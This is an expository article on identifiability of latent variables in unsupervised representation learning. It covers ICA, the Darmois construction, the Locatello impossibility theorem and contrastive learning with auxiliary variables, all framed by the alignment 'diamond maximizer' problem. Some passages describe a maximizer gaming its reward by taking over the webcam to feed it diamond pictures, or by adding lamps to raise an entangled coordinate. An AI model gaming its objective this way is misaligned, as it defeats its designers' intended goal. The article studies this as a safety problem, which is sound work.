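# Identifiability of Latent Variables in Unsupervised Representation Learning

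## Latent variables, identifiability and the diamond problem

A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate data but that nobody observes directly. The temperature at the centre of a star is latent for an astronomer who records only the star's light. Statisticians have long built models with latent variables. In unsupervised representation learning, machine-learning researchers train neural networks that form their own internal variables from unlabelled data. Either kind of model can predict its data perfectly while using variables unlike the ones that produced the data. Identifiability excludes this. If a model is identifiable, either only one version of its hidden part fits the data, or the versions that fit differ only in known, limited ways.

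Statisticians and econometricians have long studied this question. A thought experiment from AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems the goals their designers intend, makes it unusually concrete.

### The diamond maximizer

The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, fills the universe with diamond. The article *diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The score of a history of the universe is roughly the total time its carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

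The diamond goal is a useful test case because it is precise, which avoids the difficulty of spelling out complicated human values, while unlimited computing power removes the engineering difficulty. The problem is still unsolved, even in an "unreflective" version where the program runs on a computer separate from the world it acts on and never has to deal with others who predict its choices. The one difficulty that plausibly remains in that version is ontology identification, which means finding the things a goal refers to inside a model of the world that represents them in its own way.

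The program has to learn its model of the world, because a hand-written one would not be good enough to guide its actions, so its programmers do not know where or how the model represents diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article from the online alignment reference Arbital, illustrates this with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Suppose one of these hypotheses predicts the feed from a webcam flawlessly. The programmers know what its outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the webcam's bits, but they have no similar way to interpret the rest of it. Even if it contains a simulation of the world down to the last atom, there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its working memory. A hand-written model would not have this problem. In Arbital's deliberately unrealistic example, every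 carbon atom is an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and a few lines of code could count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others.

The goal concerns diamonds, which are a cause of the webcam pictures, and many causes can produce the same picture. The pictures are the one part of the model that the programmers understand, so they could define the goal by rewarding the program for pictures of diamonds. The program will then produce such pictures, but it can do so by taking control of the webcam and feeding it images, which doesn't change the amount of diamond in the universe.

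The tutorial *ontology identification* considers a less naive approach, in which the programmers show the program graphite, buckytubes and a diamond and watch which internal parts respond. One objection is that the program may later reorganise its model, and the programmers would have to start again. Another is that, even if the model never changes, a part that responds to the diamond may also respond to the good lighting in the photograph. When we can be sure that an internal variable tracks diamond and nothing else is a question about identifiability, and it can be stated mathematically.

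### Latents, observations and the encoder

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) splits the set-up into a world and a learner. The world has latent variables, or factors, z, which follow some probability distribution. An unknown mixing function g turns them into observations, x = g(z), much as a renderer turns a description of a scene into an image. The learner sees only x and trains an encoder f, which turns each observation into a representation. The composed map h = f∘g takes the latents to their representation, h(z) = f(g(z)). Nobody can compute h in practice because g is unknown, but identifiability theorems restrict what h can be.

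The running example is a room that holds some diamonds and a lamp. The first latent, z₁, is the amount of diamond, and the second, z₂, is the strength of the lighting. We measure both in standard deviations from their averages, so either can be negative. The observation x = g(z₁, z₂) is a photograph of the room, and the encoder turns it into two numbers, h₁ and h₂. We assume that g is invertible, meaning that no two combinations of diamond and lighting give the same photograph. Many theorems need this assumption. It would fail if a diamond were locked in a drawer, because the photograph would look the same without it.

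Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the general definition. A probabilistic model is a family of distributions P_θ over possible observations, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions. They illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads is θ. This model is identifiable because endless tosses would reveal θ. If a computer instead draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84 per cent heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so no number of tosses can distinguish the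 two.

In the room example, the "parameter" is a pair: the distribution of the latents and the mixing function g. Suppose a second model has a different latent distribution and a different mixing function ĝ, also invertible, but yields exactly the same distribution of photographs. Its encoder is the inverse of ĝ, so h = ĝ⁻¹∘g maps the true latents to the second model's. The latents are identifiable up to a given class of transformations if h belongs to that class for every model that fits the data perfectly. Requiring h to leave every latent unchanged would be too strict. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) states this definition from the encoder's side. A smaller class gives a stronger guarantee, but under only the assumptions made so far, the class is too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

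### Classes of ambiguity

Most theorems in the field identify the latent variables up to one of four classes of maps. Each row of the table gives one map h that the class in that row permits for the room.

| Identifiable up to | Example of h(z₁, z₂) | What became of the diamond variable |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise transformations | (−z₂, z₁³) | It has a coordinate of its own, on a distorted scale |
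| Linear transformations | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − 2z₂) | It is in both coordinates, and (2h₁ + h₂)/3 restores it |
| Orthogonal transformations | ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₂ − z₁)/√2) | It is in both coordinates, and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 restores it |
| Block transformations, with diamond as the block | (z₁³, z₁ + z₂) | It has a coordinate of its own, while the lighting may stay mixed with it |

Element-wise identifiability is the natural target for the whole set of latents. It means that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true latent, though which one is not known in advance. Some theorems give a stronger guarantee, identifiability up to a signed permutation, where the learned coordinates can differ from the true latents only in order and sign.

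Linear identifiability allows h to be any invertible matrix, sometimes with a constant added. The representation in the second row contains all the information about the room, but neither coordinate is the amount of diamond. Such a representation is usually called entangled, meaning that a single coordinate depends on several true latents. Linear entanglement is relatively mild, because three photographs with known amounts of diamond would normally be enough to find the two weights and the constant that restore z₁. With a thousand latents, it would take about a thousand and one photographs. When h can be an arbitrary curved function, no fixed number of photographs is enough.

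Orthogonal transformations are the linear ones that preserve distances, namely rotations and reflections. They remain possible after the common step of requiring the latents to have mean zero, unit variance and no correlation with one another. This requirement removes part of the linear ambiguity, but any rotation of such latents also meets it, as *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) explains. Klindt and colleagues prove identifiability up to an orthogonal transformation, h(z) = Qz with Q orthogonal, for one training method and Gaussian latents.

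*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) explains why a rotation can do harm, using an example similar to the diamond problem. A representation that mixes an object's position with the illumination predicts a scene just as well as one that keeps them apart, but a controller that can change only one learned variable cannot move the object without changing the light. The representation in the third row of the table has the same defect. Raising h₁ by one unit while holding h₂ fixed increases both diamond and lighting by about 0.71. A program that maximises h₁ therefore gains as much from a standard deviation of extra lamplight as from a standard deviation of extra diamond, and the lamplight costs less.

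Block identifiability separates a group of latents from the rest, without guaranteeing that the latents within the group are separated from each other. The definition in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) requires the learned block to contain "all and only information" about the true block, up to an invertible function. If diamond is alone in the block, as in the table, this is enough for the diamond problem, even though the lighting coordinate is still a mixture. It is useless for the problem if the block contains both diamond and lighting, with only the camera angle separated out, because diamond and lighting can then be mixed in any invertible way, including nonlinearly. A single theorem can also give different guarantees for different latents, as in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), which has a result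 with element-wise recovery for some latents and block-wise recovery for the others.

### Order, sign and units

Every theorem about unlabelled data leaves the order, sign and units of the latent variables ambiguous. For any model of the room, we can build a second one that lists the lighting first, negates the amount of diamond and measures it in carats, with a mixing function that undoes these changes before rendering the photograph. The two models give the same photographs with the same probabilities, so no photograph can be evidence for one over the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the model does not even define an order for the latents, and that setting each variance to one, the usual way to fix the units, is only a convention. If the mixing function can be nonlinear, the units are more ambiguous still, because any smooth, strictly increasing function of the amount of diamond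 is as good a latent as the amount itself.

For most scientific uses, the ambiguity of a latent variable's sign hardly matters. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, ask whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left, a question with no correct answer. In *Statistical analysis of block structured latent variable models* (2026), the analyst sets the sign by declaring that certain test items respond positively to a factor, based on what the factor is supposed to mean.

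Errors in sign and units matter more for a diamond maximizer. With the wrong sign, it destroys diamonds. Distorted units also do damage when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a sure 1.2 units of diamond is better on average than an even chance of 2 units or none, which averages 1. But a program that maximizes the average of z₁³ takes the gamble, because the cubed values average 4 for the gamble and 1.7 for the sure option. So even a perfect element-wise theorem leaves a little to be settled by information from outside the data. Once somebody has found the right coordinate, two photographs and a person who knows which room holds more diamond can settle its sign, but not its scale.

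### Identifiability and estimation

All these definitions assume infinite data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to estimate it. Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to the right answer with a finite sample and an imperfect training procedure. In the example of the computer that imitates a coin, more tosses improve the estimate of μ/σ without limit, but they never improve the estimate of μ, because μ is not identifiable.

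Identifiability is a standard assumption in proofs that an estimate converges to the truth, but an identifiable model may still need more data than anyone has, or its training may get stuck. Theorems that allow for imperfect fitting are rarer. Klindt and colleagues prove one for their method, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to two related views of a scene. Let ρ be the correlation between the latents of the two views, and let δ be the gap between the loss training reaches and the best possible loss. If the learned coordinates have exactly unit variance and no correlation, the average squared distance between h(z) and some rotation or reflection of z is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.06. It uses averages over the whole distribution, so it covers imperfect training but not errors from small samples.

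### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

"Identifiable" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always distinguish them. Nelson and colleagues define both over all the settings of a network's weights that reach the lowest possible training loss. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two of these settings give the same representation, apart from a transformation in the class. It is structurally identifiable if the representation from each setting matches the latents of the process that generated the data, again apart from a transformation in the class. They summarize the first property as making representations consistent and the second as making them consistently "correct". Both definitions can include an error tolerance.

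A straight line fitted to curved data shows how statistical and structural identifiability differ. Everyone who runs the regression on enough data gets the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable. But the line does not recover the curve that produced the data, as structural identifiability would require. Nelson and colleagues trace the structural notion to econometric work that Koopmans and Reiersøl published in 1950, and note that it depends on assuming that a true structure exists and specifying its kind.

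The diamond problem needs the structural notion of identifiability. A hundred networks trained separately on photographs of the room could all learn the same first coordinate, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which one might call glitter. They would agree perfectly, but a maximizer aimed at that coordinate would add lamps to the room. A guarantee that one learned coordinate matches z₁ up to an invertible function would help, even if the other latents stay mixed among themselves.

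Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to illustrate a difficulty with the phrase "the true latents". Temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured, but physical laws let only two of them vary freely. A learner that keeps only temperature and current loses no information, though it would not be wrong to include a variable for voltage as well. Which description is right depends on what it is used for. The amount of diamond is like the voltage, because the arrangement of the atoms completely determines it. A structural theorem therefore helps with diamond only if its assumptions hold for a description of the world in which the amount of diamond is one of the latents, or a block of its own.

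Experimenters who know the true latents, usually because they generated the data, check recovery with two common scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between each true latent and the learned coordinate paired with it, using the one-to-one pairing that makes this average highest. The linear-probe R² is the share of the variance in the true latents that a linear regression on the representation explains. If diamond and lighting vary independently, the glitter representation in the third row of the table has an R² of 1 and an MCC of 0.71.

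## Why observations alone do not determine the latent variables

The ambiguity of the latents depends mainly on which mixing functions are allowed. If the function must be linear, mild assumptions about the latents identify them up to order, sign and scale. If it can be any smooth invertible function, and the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, no assumption about the latents' distribution will identify them, however many observations we collect.

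### Linear mixing

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latents are statistically independent and that each observed variable is a weighted sum of them, x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. The usual example is a cocktail party where several microphones each record a different mixture of the guests' voices, and the task is to recover each voice. In the room with the diamonds and the lamp, we can replace the camera with two light meters that each record a different weighted sum of diamond and lighting.

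As before, requiring unit variance and no correlation leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. Whether we can find the rotation depends on the shape of the latents' distribution. Suppose both latents are uniform, so that a plot of many rooms, with diamond on one axis and lighting on the other, fills a square. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees stands the square on a corner. The new coordinates are glitter, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and a contrast, (z₂ − z₁)/√2. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because when glitter is at its maximum, both latents are too, so the contrast must be zero. Rotating the plot until its coordinates are independent therefore sets the square upright again, with diamond and lighting on separate axes.

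This fails if both latents are Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the plot is a round cloud that looks the same at every angle. Glitter and contrast are then just as independent as diamond and lighting. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the failure by counting. Covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Two readings have only three covariances, counting the variances, while A has four entries, so one number, the angle, remains undetermined.

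Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independent latents are identifiable up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) traces the mathematics behind this result to theorems that Darmois and Skitovich published in the 1950s, which Comon and others later rediscovered and popularized.

A short proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows why one Gaussian latent is harmless and two are not. With two latents, it comes down to a single equation. Let y₁ and y₂ be the latents after a rotation by an angle θ, and suppose that they are independent too. The logarithm of their joint density is then a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. In terms of the latents' own densities, p₁ and p₂, this means that

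sin θ cos θ · [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

The equation holds if sin θ cos θ = 0. The rotation is then by a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the latents or flips their signs. For any other angle, the bracket must be zero for every combination of z₁ and z₂, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Only a Gaussian density has a logarithm with a constant second derivative, so both latents must be Gaussian. Unlike the older theorems, this proof requires smooth densities.

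In practice, one can find the rotation by looking for the least Gaussian directions in the data, since a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. Forré makes this precise with excess kurtosis, which is based on fourth powers and is zero for a Gaussian. A uniform variable has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Glitter, made from two of them, has only −0.6, so a search for the value furthest from zero finds diamond or lighting rather than glitter. However, a variable that is zero two-thirds of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be a or −a, is not Gaussian but has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero. If all the latents were like this, they would still be identifiable, but this search would not find them.

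### The Darmois construction

When ICA is extended to nonlinear mixing, training an encoder until its outputs are independent does not guarantee that each output is a function of one latent. Georges Darmois showed in 1952 how to construct independent variables from any observations x₁, …, xₙ with a joint density, and each of these variables may depend on several latents.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, give the general recipe. Each new coordinate is the conditional cumulative distribution of one observation given the earlier ones:

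yᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

In other words, y₁ is the percentile rank of x₁ among all cases, written as a number between 0 and 1. Similarly, y₂ is the rank of x₂ among the cases that share the same x₁, y₃ is the rank of x₃ among the cases that share both x₁ and x₂, and so on.

Percentile ranks of a continuous quantity are always uniform, because a tenth of the cases fall below the tenth percentile, a fifth below the twentieth, and so on. So y₁ is uniform, and y₂ is uniform within every group of cases that share a value of x₁. Since y₂ has the same distribution in every group, it is independent of x₁ and therefore of y₁. The same argument applies to each later coordinate.

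The two light meters show how misleading the result can be. Suppose diamond and lighting are measured as percentile ranks, so that both latents are uniform between 0 and 1. The first meter reads x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and the second reads x₂ = z₂. A room with 0.9 diamond and 0.5 lighting gives readings of 1.4 and 0.5. The first reading is below 1.4 in 82 per cent of rooms, so y₁ = 0.82. Among rooms where it is exactly 1.4, lighting is uniform between 0.4 and 1, and 0.5 is a sixth of the way up that range, so y₂ = 0.17. A room with the two latents swapped, 0.5 diamond and 0.9 lighting, gives (0.82, 0.83). Both rooms have the same y₁ because y₁ is the percentile rank of glitter, not of diamond. Yet y₁ and y₂ are uniform and independent, as diamond and lighting are.

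If we start with the second meter instead, the first new coordinate is the rank of x₂, which is the lighting itself. The second is the rank of x₁ among rooms with the same lighting, which is the amount of diamond. So one order recovers the latents perfectly and the other produces glitter, and we can't tell from the readings which order to use. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the general situation absurd, because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the independent components. The mixing in this example is linear, and linear ICA would have recovered both latents. The ambiguity arises because we allow the encoder to be nonlinear.

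In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; full version published in 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and showed how to construct families of them, each indexed by a parameter. We can get more solutions by transforming the data before applying the Darmois construction. For example, we can rotate the two readings by any angle θ, so that the first becomes x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, and then compute the ranks as before. Each angle gives a pair of independent coordinates, and the proportions in which the first coordinate depends on diamond and lighting change with the angle. Any smooth invertible transformation can replace the rotation.

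Non-Gaussianity solves the linear problem but does not help here. We can stretch or compress each yᵢ to give it any distribution we like, including the exact distribution of a true latent, and the coordinates stay independent. Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction produces independent coordinates even when the true latents are not independent. Independent encoder outputs therefore do not show that the true latents are independent, or that the encoder has found them.

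### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

By the late 2010s, many machine-learning researchers were training networks without labels to find "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation in the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations without labels is impossible in general. Their proof applies directly to these networks.

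Their theorem concerns two or more independent latents with a joint density. It establishes that there are infinitely many invertible maps f, from the set of possible latent values onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every coordinate of f(z) depends on every latent. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

We can build one in three steps, shown here for the room with z = (0.9, 0.5). We first replace each latent with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile. The ninetieth percentile is 1.28 and the fiftieth is 0, so we get (1.28, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting these values back into percentile ranks gives about (0.82, 0.82).

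Across all rooms, the first step turns the independent uniform latents into independent Gaussians, the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and the last step turns them back into independent uniform variables. The final distribution is the same as the original, but each coordinate now depends on both original latents. If the lamp is turned up from 0.5 to 0.7 and the diamonds stay the same, both coordinates change, from (0.82, 0.82) to about (0.70, 0.90). We can't detect this mixing from the corners of the square, as we could in the linear case, because the full map takes the square onto itself.

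As with order, sign and units, we can now build a second model of the room that produces the same distribution of photographs as the first. Its latents are ẑ = f(z) and its mixing function is g∘f⁻¹. This time even the distribution of the latents is the same in both models. An encoder that recovers the latents of one model is entangled with respect to those of the other, so no method that uses only photographs can recover the true latents in both cases. If the first model is true, an encoder that recovers ẑ fits the data perfectly but has a mean correlation coefficient of only 0.69.

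Any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such maps. Locatello and colleagues use reflections instead, with a parameter that can take any value between 0 and 0.5, and their proof works for any number of latents above one. The latents don't have to be uniform, because percentile ranks can convert any continuous distribution into a Gaussian and back. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the ICA literature already had similar results, but they add an explicit construction of latents that are completely entangled with the originals, which works even for distributions without the rotational symmetry of a Gaussian.

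### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about arbitrary generative models. For every world in which a method succeeds, there is another world with the same photographs in which it fails. This does not imply that the method fails in our world, as Locatello et al.'s *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. The theorem does not account for the structure that real generative processes may have, and a network might naturally learn z rather than f(z).

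The second model of the room has a rather contrived mixing function, which has to convert ẑ into Gaussian values, rotate them back and convert them again before applying g. A learner that prefers simpler mixing functions might well choose the first model. Such a preference is an inductive bias, meaning anything that leads a learner to favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the bias must narrow the solutions down to a specific set, and that the data must come from a process for which that set contains the truth. If the simplest description of the room used glitter, a preference for simplicity would make the learner more likely to choose the wrong model.

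The proof covers only independent latents, although the authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the learner has only separate observations from one distribution. Most positive results drop one of the theorem's conditions, by adding an auxiliary variable such as time or a label, or by restricting the mixing functions.

### Fourteen thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues tested on a large scale whether the methods then in use had suitable inductive biases. They compared six versions of the variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over possible representations, and a decoder network is trained to reconstruct the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty that keeps the representations close to a fixed prior distribution, usually independent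 standard Gaussians. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that this prior brings back the rotation problem of linear ICA, in addition to the nonlinear problem.

The six methods differ in how they encourage disentanglement:

- β-VAE gives the penalty more weight, by a factor β.
- AnnealedVAE gradually lets the representation carry more information, so that the network can concentrate on one factor at a time.
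- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the coordinates.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariances between coordinates towards zero.

The experimenters trained each method on eight image data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 14,400 models. The seeds set the network's starting weights and the other random parts of training. Every model had the same network architecture, optimiser and number of coordinates (ten). Most of the images were synthetic, but one data set consisted of real images of a robotic arm. The networks never saw the true factors, but the experimenters knew them for every image, so they could score each model on several measures of disentanglement.

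The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average, less than the number of papers proposing new methods might suggest. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed beat a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed. These are averages, and the share varied widely. For one measure, the method explained 1 per cent of the variance on one data set and 90 per cent on another.

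With the penalties, the coordinates of random samples from the encoder were mostly uncorrelated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE the coordinates of the mean became more dependent as the penalty grew. Even independent coordinates would not have been enough to identify the latent variables, as the Darmois construction shows.

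Some of the models were well disentangled. The practical problem was to pick them out without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, could identify the good models, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a data set with labels and transferring the choice to another. They compared the result with a model picked at random, counting ties as successes:

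| Where the chosen setting was tested, with a new random seed | Did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different measure | 52.7% |

Only the result in the first row is impressive, and it requires labels for the data set one wants to disentangle. Even with a good setting, the result still depends on the random seed.

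Measures of disentanglement can rank the same models differently. In one comparison, two models looked about equally disentangled to the eye, but they scored 0.66 and 0.33 on one measure and 0.77 and 0.94 on another. The study also found no evidence that more disentangled representations let a later classifier learn from fewer examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting them.

These results describe the methods of their time. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) covered 12,000 models and seven data sets, and the 2020 version extended it. All the networks were small convolutional ones trained on 64-by-64-pixel images. The true factors were few, independent and uniformly distributed. They also took discrete values, so the theorem, which requires a density, does not strictly apply to them. The experiment therefore provides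 evidence separate from the theorem that the biases of six particular methods did not reliably lead to the true factors, even on simple artificial data. It does not show what much larger networks with different training would find.

### How large is the ambiguity?

A model that is not identifiable may still be close to identifiable. If all the solutions that fit the data are nearly the same, it hardly matters which one we get. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (Chengyu Cui and Gongjun Xu, November 2026) examines this idea for a specific class of models.

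In this class of models, the observations are p yes-or-no variables, such as the answers to an exam with p questions. Each person has a small, known number of latent abilities, z. The probability of a correct answer to question j is f(βⱼ + αⱼᵀz), where βⱼ reflects how easy the question is, αⱼ contains the weight of each ability, and f is a known increasing function with values between 0 and 1, such as the logistic curve. Given the abilities, the answers are independent. The distribution of abilities in the population is unknown and can have almost any shape. The class includes standard models of psychological testing and some simple generative models of black-and-white images.

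Exact identifiability fails for almost all parameter values in this class. A rough reason is that an arbitrary distribution of abilities has infinitely many degrees of freedom, while the data can only give finitely many independent numbers. An exam with ten questions, for example, has 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so even unlimited data give only 1,023 independent numbers. If we make one question slightly easier, we can change the distribution of abilities so that every pattern keeps the same probability. Cui and Xu prove that such a compensating distribution exists for every sufficiently small change in the parameters. One still exists if we fix the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments.

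Their second theorem limits how far apart two such solutions can be. Ignoring rotations of the latents, the largest possible difference between their parameters is at most

C · exp(−c (log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants. This shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. If both constants were 1, the bound would be about 0.005 for ten questions and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a hundred. The theorem gives no values for them, so it cannot tell an analyst how many questions are enough.

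The ambiguity shrinks because a long exam nearly determines each person's abilities. The remaining uncertainty is of order 1/√p, which leaves little room to reshape the distribution of abilities. To get the precise rate, Cui and Xu express the parameters as a series in this uncertainty. Stopping after N terms leaves an error of about e^(CN²) · p^(−(N+1)/2). Adding terms shrinks the second factor but increases the first, and letting N grow in proportion to log p balances the two and gives the bound.

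In the simulations, the ambiguity was tiny even for short exams. With one latent and six questions, a change in the distribution of abilities could compensate for stretching all the weights by at most about one part in 10³⁴. The ambiguity was larger with three latents, but it also fell quickly as the exams got longer. The simulations covered only three kinds of change to the parameters because searching over all of them would take too much computation, so other changes may allow more ambiguity, within the bound.

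The theorem requires that the parameters stay within fixed limits, that extreme abilities be about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, and that every latent continue to affect the answers as the exam gets longer. The last condition matters for the diamond problem. Cui and Xu also show that a model with an extra latent that has very weak influence can give exactly the same distribution of observations as a model without it, because the distribution of the other latents can absorb its effect. If diamond barely affected the readings, a model with no diamond variable could fit them perfectly.

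This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any mixing function. In the exam model, each probability depends on a weighted sum of the latents through a known curve. Replacing z with the ẑ of their theorem would turn that sum into a complicated nonlinear function, which the model does not allow. The only ambiguity that remains as p grows is a rotation or reflection of the latents. Removing it requires a further assumption, usually that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, as in linear ICA.

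Photographs of a room do not belong to this class, even in black and white. A chair can hide a diamond from one angle and not from another, so a pixel's brightness is not a fixed function of a weighted sum of the room's latents. Cui and Xu suggest their technique could be a starting point for more general nonlinear models, but leave that to future work.

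## Time, labels and other side information

The impossibility theorem assumes that all observations come from one distribution. Suppose instead that the distribution of the latents depends on something recorded with each photograph of the room, such as the time of day. This recorded quantity is called an auxiliary variable, written u. False latents that are independent of each other at one value of u will usually be dependent at another, which lets us rule them out.

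At night, let diamond and lighting be independent Gaussians with variance 1. Night photographs alone then cannot rule out glitter, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and contrast, (z₂ − z₁)/√2, as the latent variables. By day, changing weather raises the variance of lighting to 4. Diamond and lighting remain independent, but glitter and contrast now have a covariance of 1.5, half the difference between the variances of lighting and diamond, and a correlation of 0.6. An encoder whose outputs must be independent both at night and by day therefore cannot output glitter and contrast.

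With a nonlinear mixing function, the Darmois construction still gives independent coordinates for the night photographs, but the same encoder must also do this for the day photographs. Hyvärinen and colleagues write in their review that the number of independence constraints is basically multiplied by the number of contexts.

The latents only have to be independent at each fixed value of u. If jewellers' shops have more diamonds and brighter lamps than warehouses, diamond and lighting are correlated across all buildings. The theorems allow this, as long as the two are independent among shops and among warehouses.

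### Generalized contrastive learning

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turn this idea into a training method:

1. Collect observations x, each with its true u.
2. Make a second data set by shuffling the values of u, so that a noon photograph may carry the label "midnight".
3. Train a network to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. The network computes one feature per latent, h₁(x), …, hₙ(x), and gives each feature a score ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u). If the scores add up to r, the network's probability that the pair is a true one is 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ).
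4. Discard the scores and keep the features.

With infinite data, a flexible enough network and the conditions below, each feature is an invertible function of exactly one latent.

The proof starts from the best possible classifier. Suppose a certain photograph is three times as common at noon as overall. The pair of this photograph and "noon" is then three times as common in the true data as in the shuffled data, so the best classifier gives it a 3/4 probability of coming from the true data, and r = log 3. In general, r = log p(x | u) − log p(x).

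Each of these two densities is a density of the latents multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space near x. The factor is the same in both, because u does not affect the mixing function, so it cancels. Writing qᵢ(zᵢ, u) for log p(zᵢ | u), we get

ψ₁(h₁, u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ, u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u) − log p(z).

We now treat the latents as functions of the features and differentiate both sides with respect to two different features, hⱼ and hₖ. The left side becomes zero, because each of its terms contains only one feature. Rearranging the rest gives

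Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂hₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂hⱼ∂hₖ] = ∂² log p(z)/∂hⱼ∂hₖ,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to zᵢ. The right side does not contain u. If we subtract this equation at one value, u₀, from the same equation at other values of u, the right side disappears.

This leaves linear equations with 2n unknowns. Each latent contributes two, the product (∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂hₖ) and the mixed second derivative. The coefficients are the changes in qᵢ″ and qᵢ′ between u₀ and the other values. If 2n of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. If the product is zero, zᵢ does not depend on both hⱼ and hₖ. Since this holds for every pair of features, each latent depends on only one feature, and because the map is invertible, no two latents depend on the same feature.

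### The variability condition

The proof requires u to change the latents' distributions in enough different ways. Let w(z, u) be the vector of first and second derivatives, (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″). The variability condition is that for every z there are 2n + 1 values of u, written u₀, …, u₂ₙ, for which the 2n vectors w(z, uⱼ) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent. Ten latents, for example, require 21 values of u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner regard this as their only assumption that is not weak or natural.

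For two Gaussian latents, five kinds of room are enough if they differ as follows:

| Kind of room | Diamond | Lighting | Change in (q₁′, q₂′, q₁″, q₂″) from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | |
| More diamond | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| More variable diamond | mean 0, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 1 | (¾z₁, 0, ¾, 0) |
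| Brighter | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| More variable lighting | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 4 | (0, ¾z₂, 0, ¾) |

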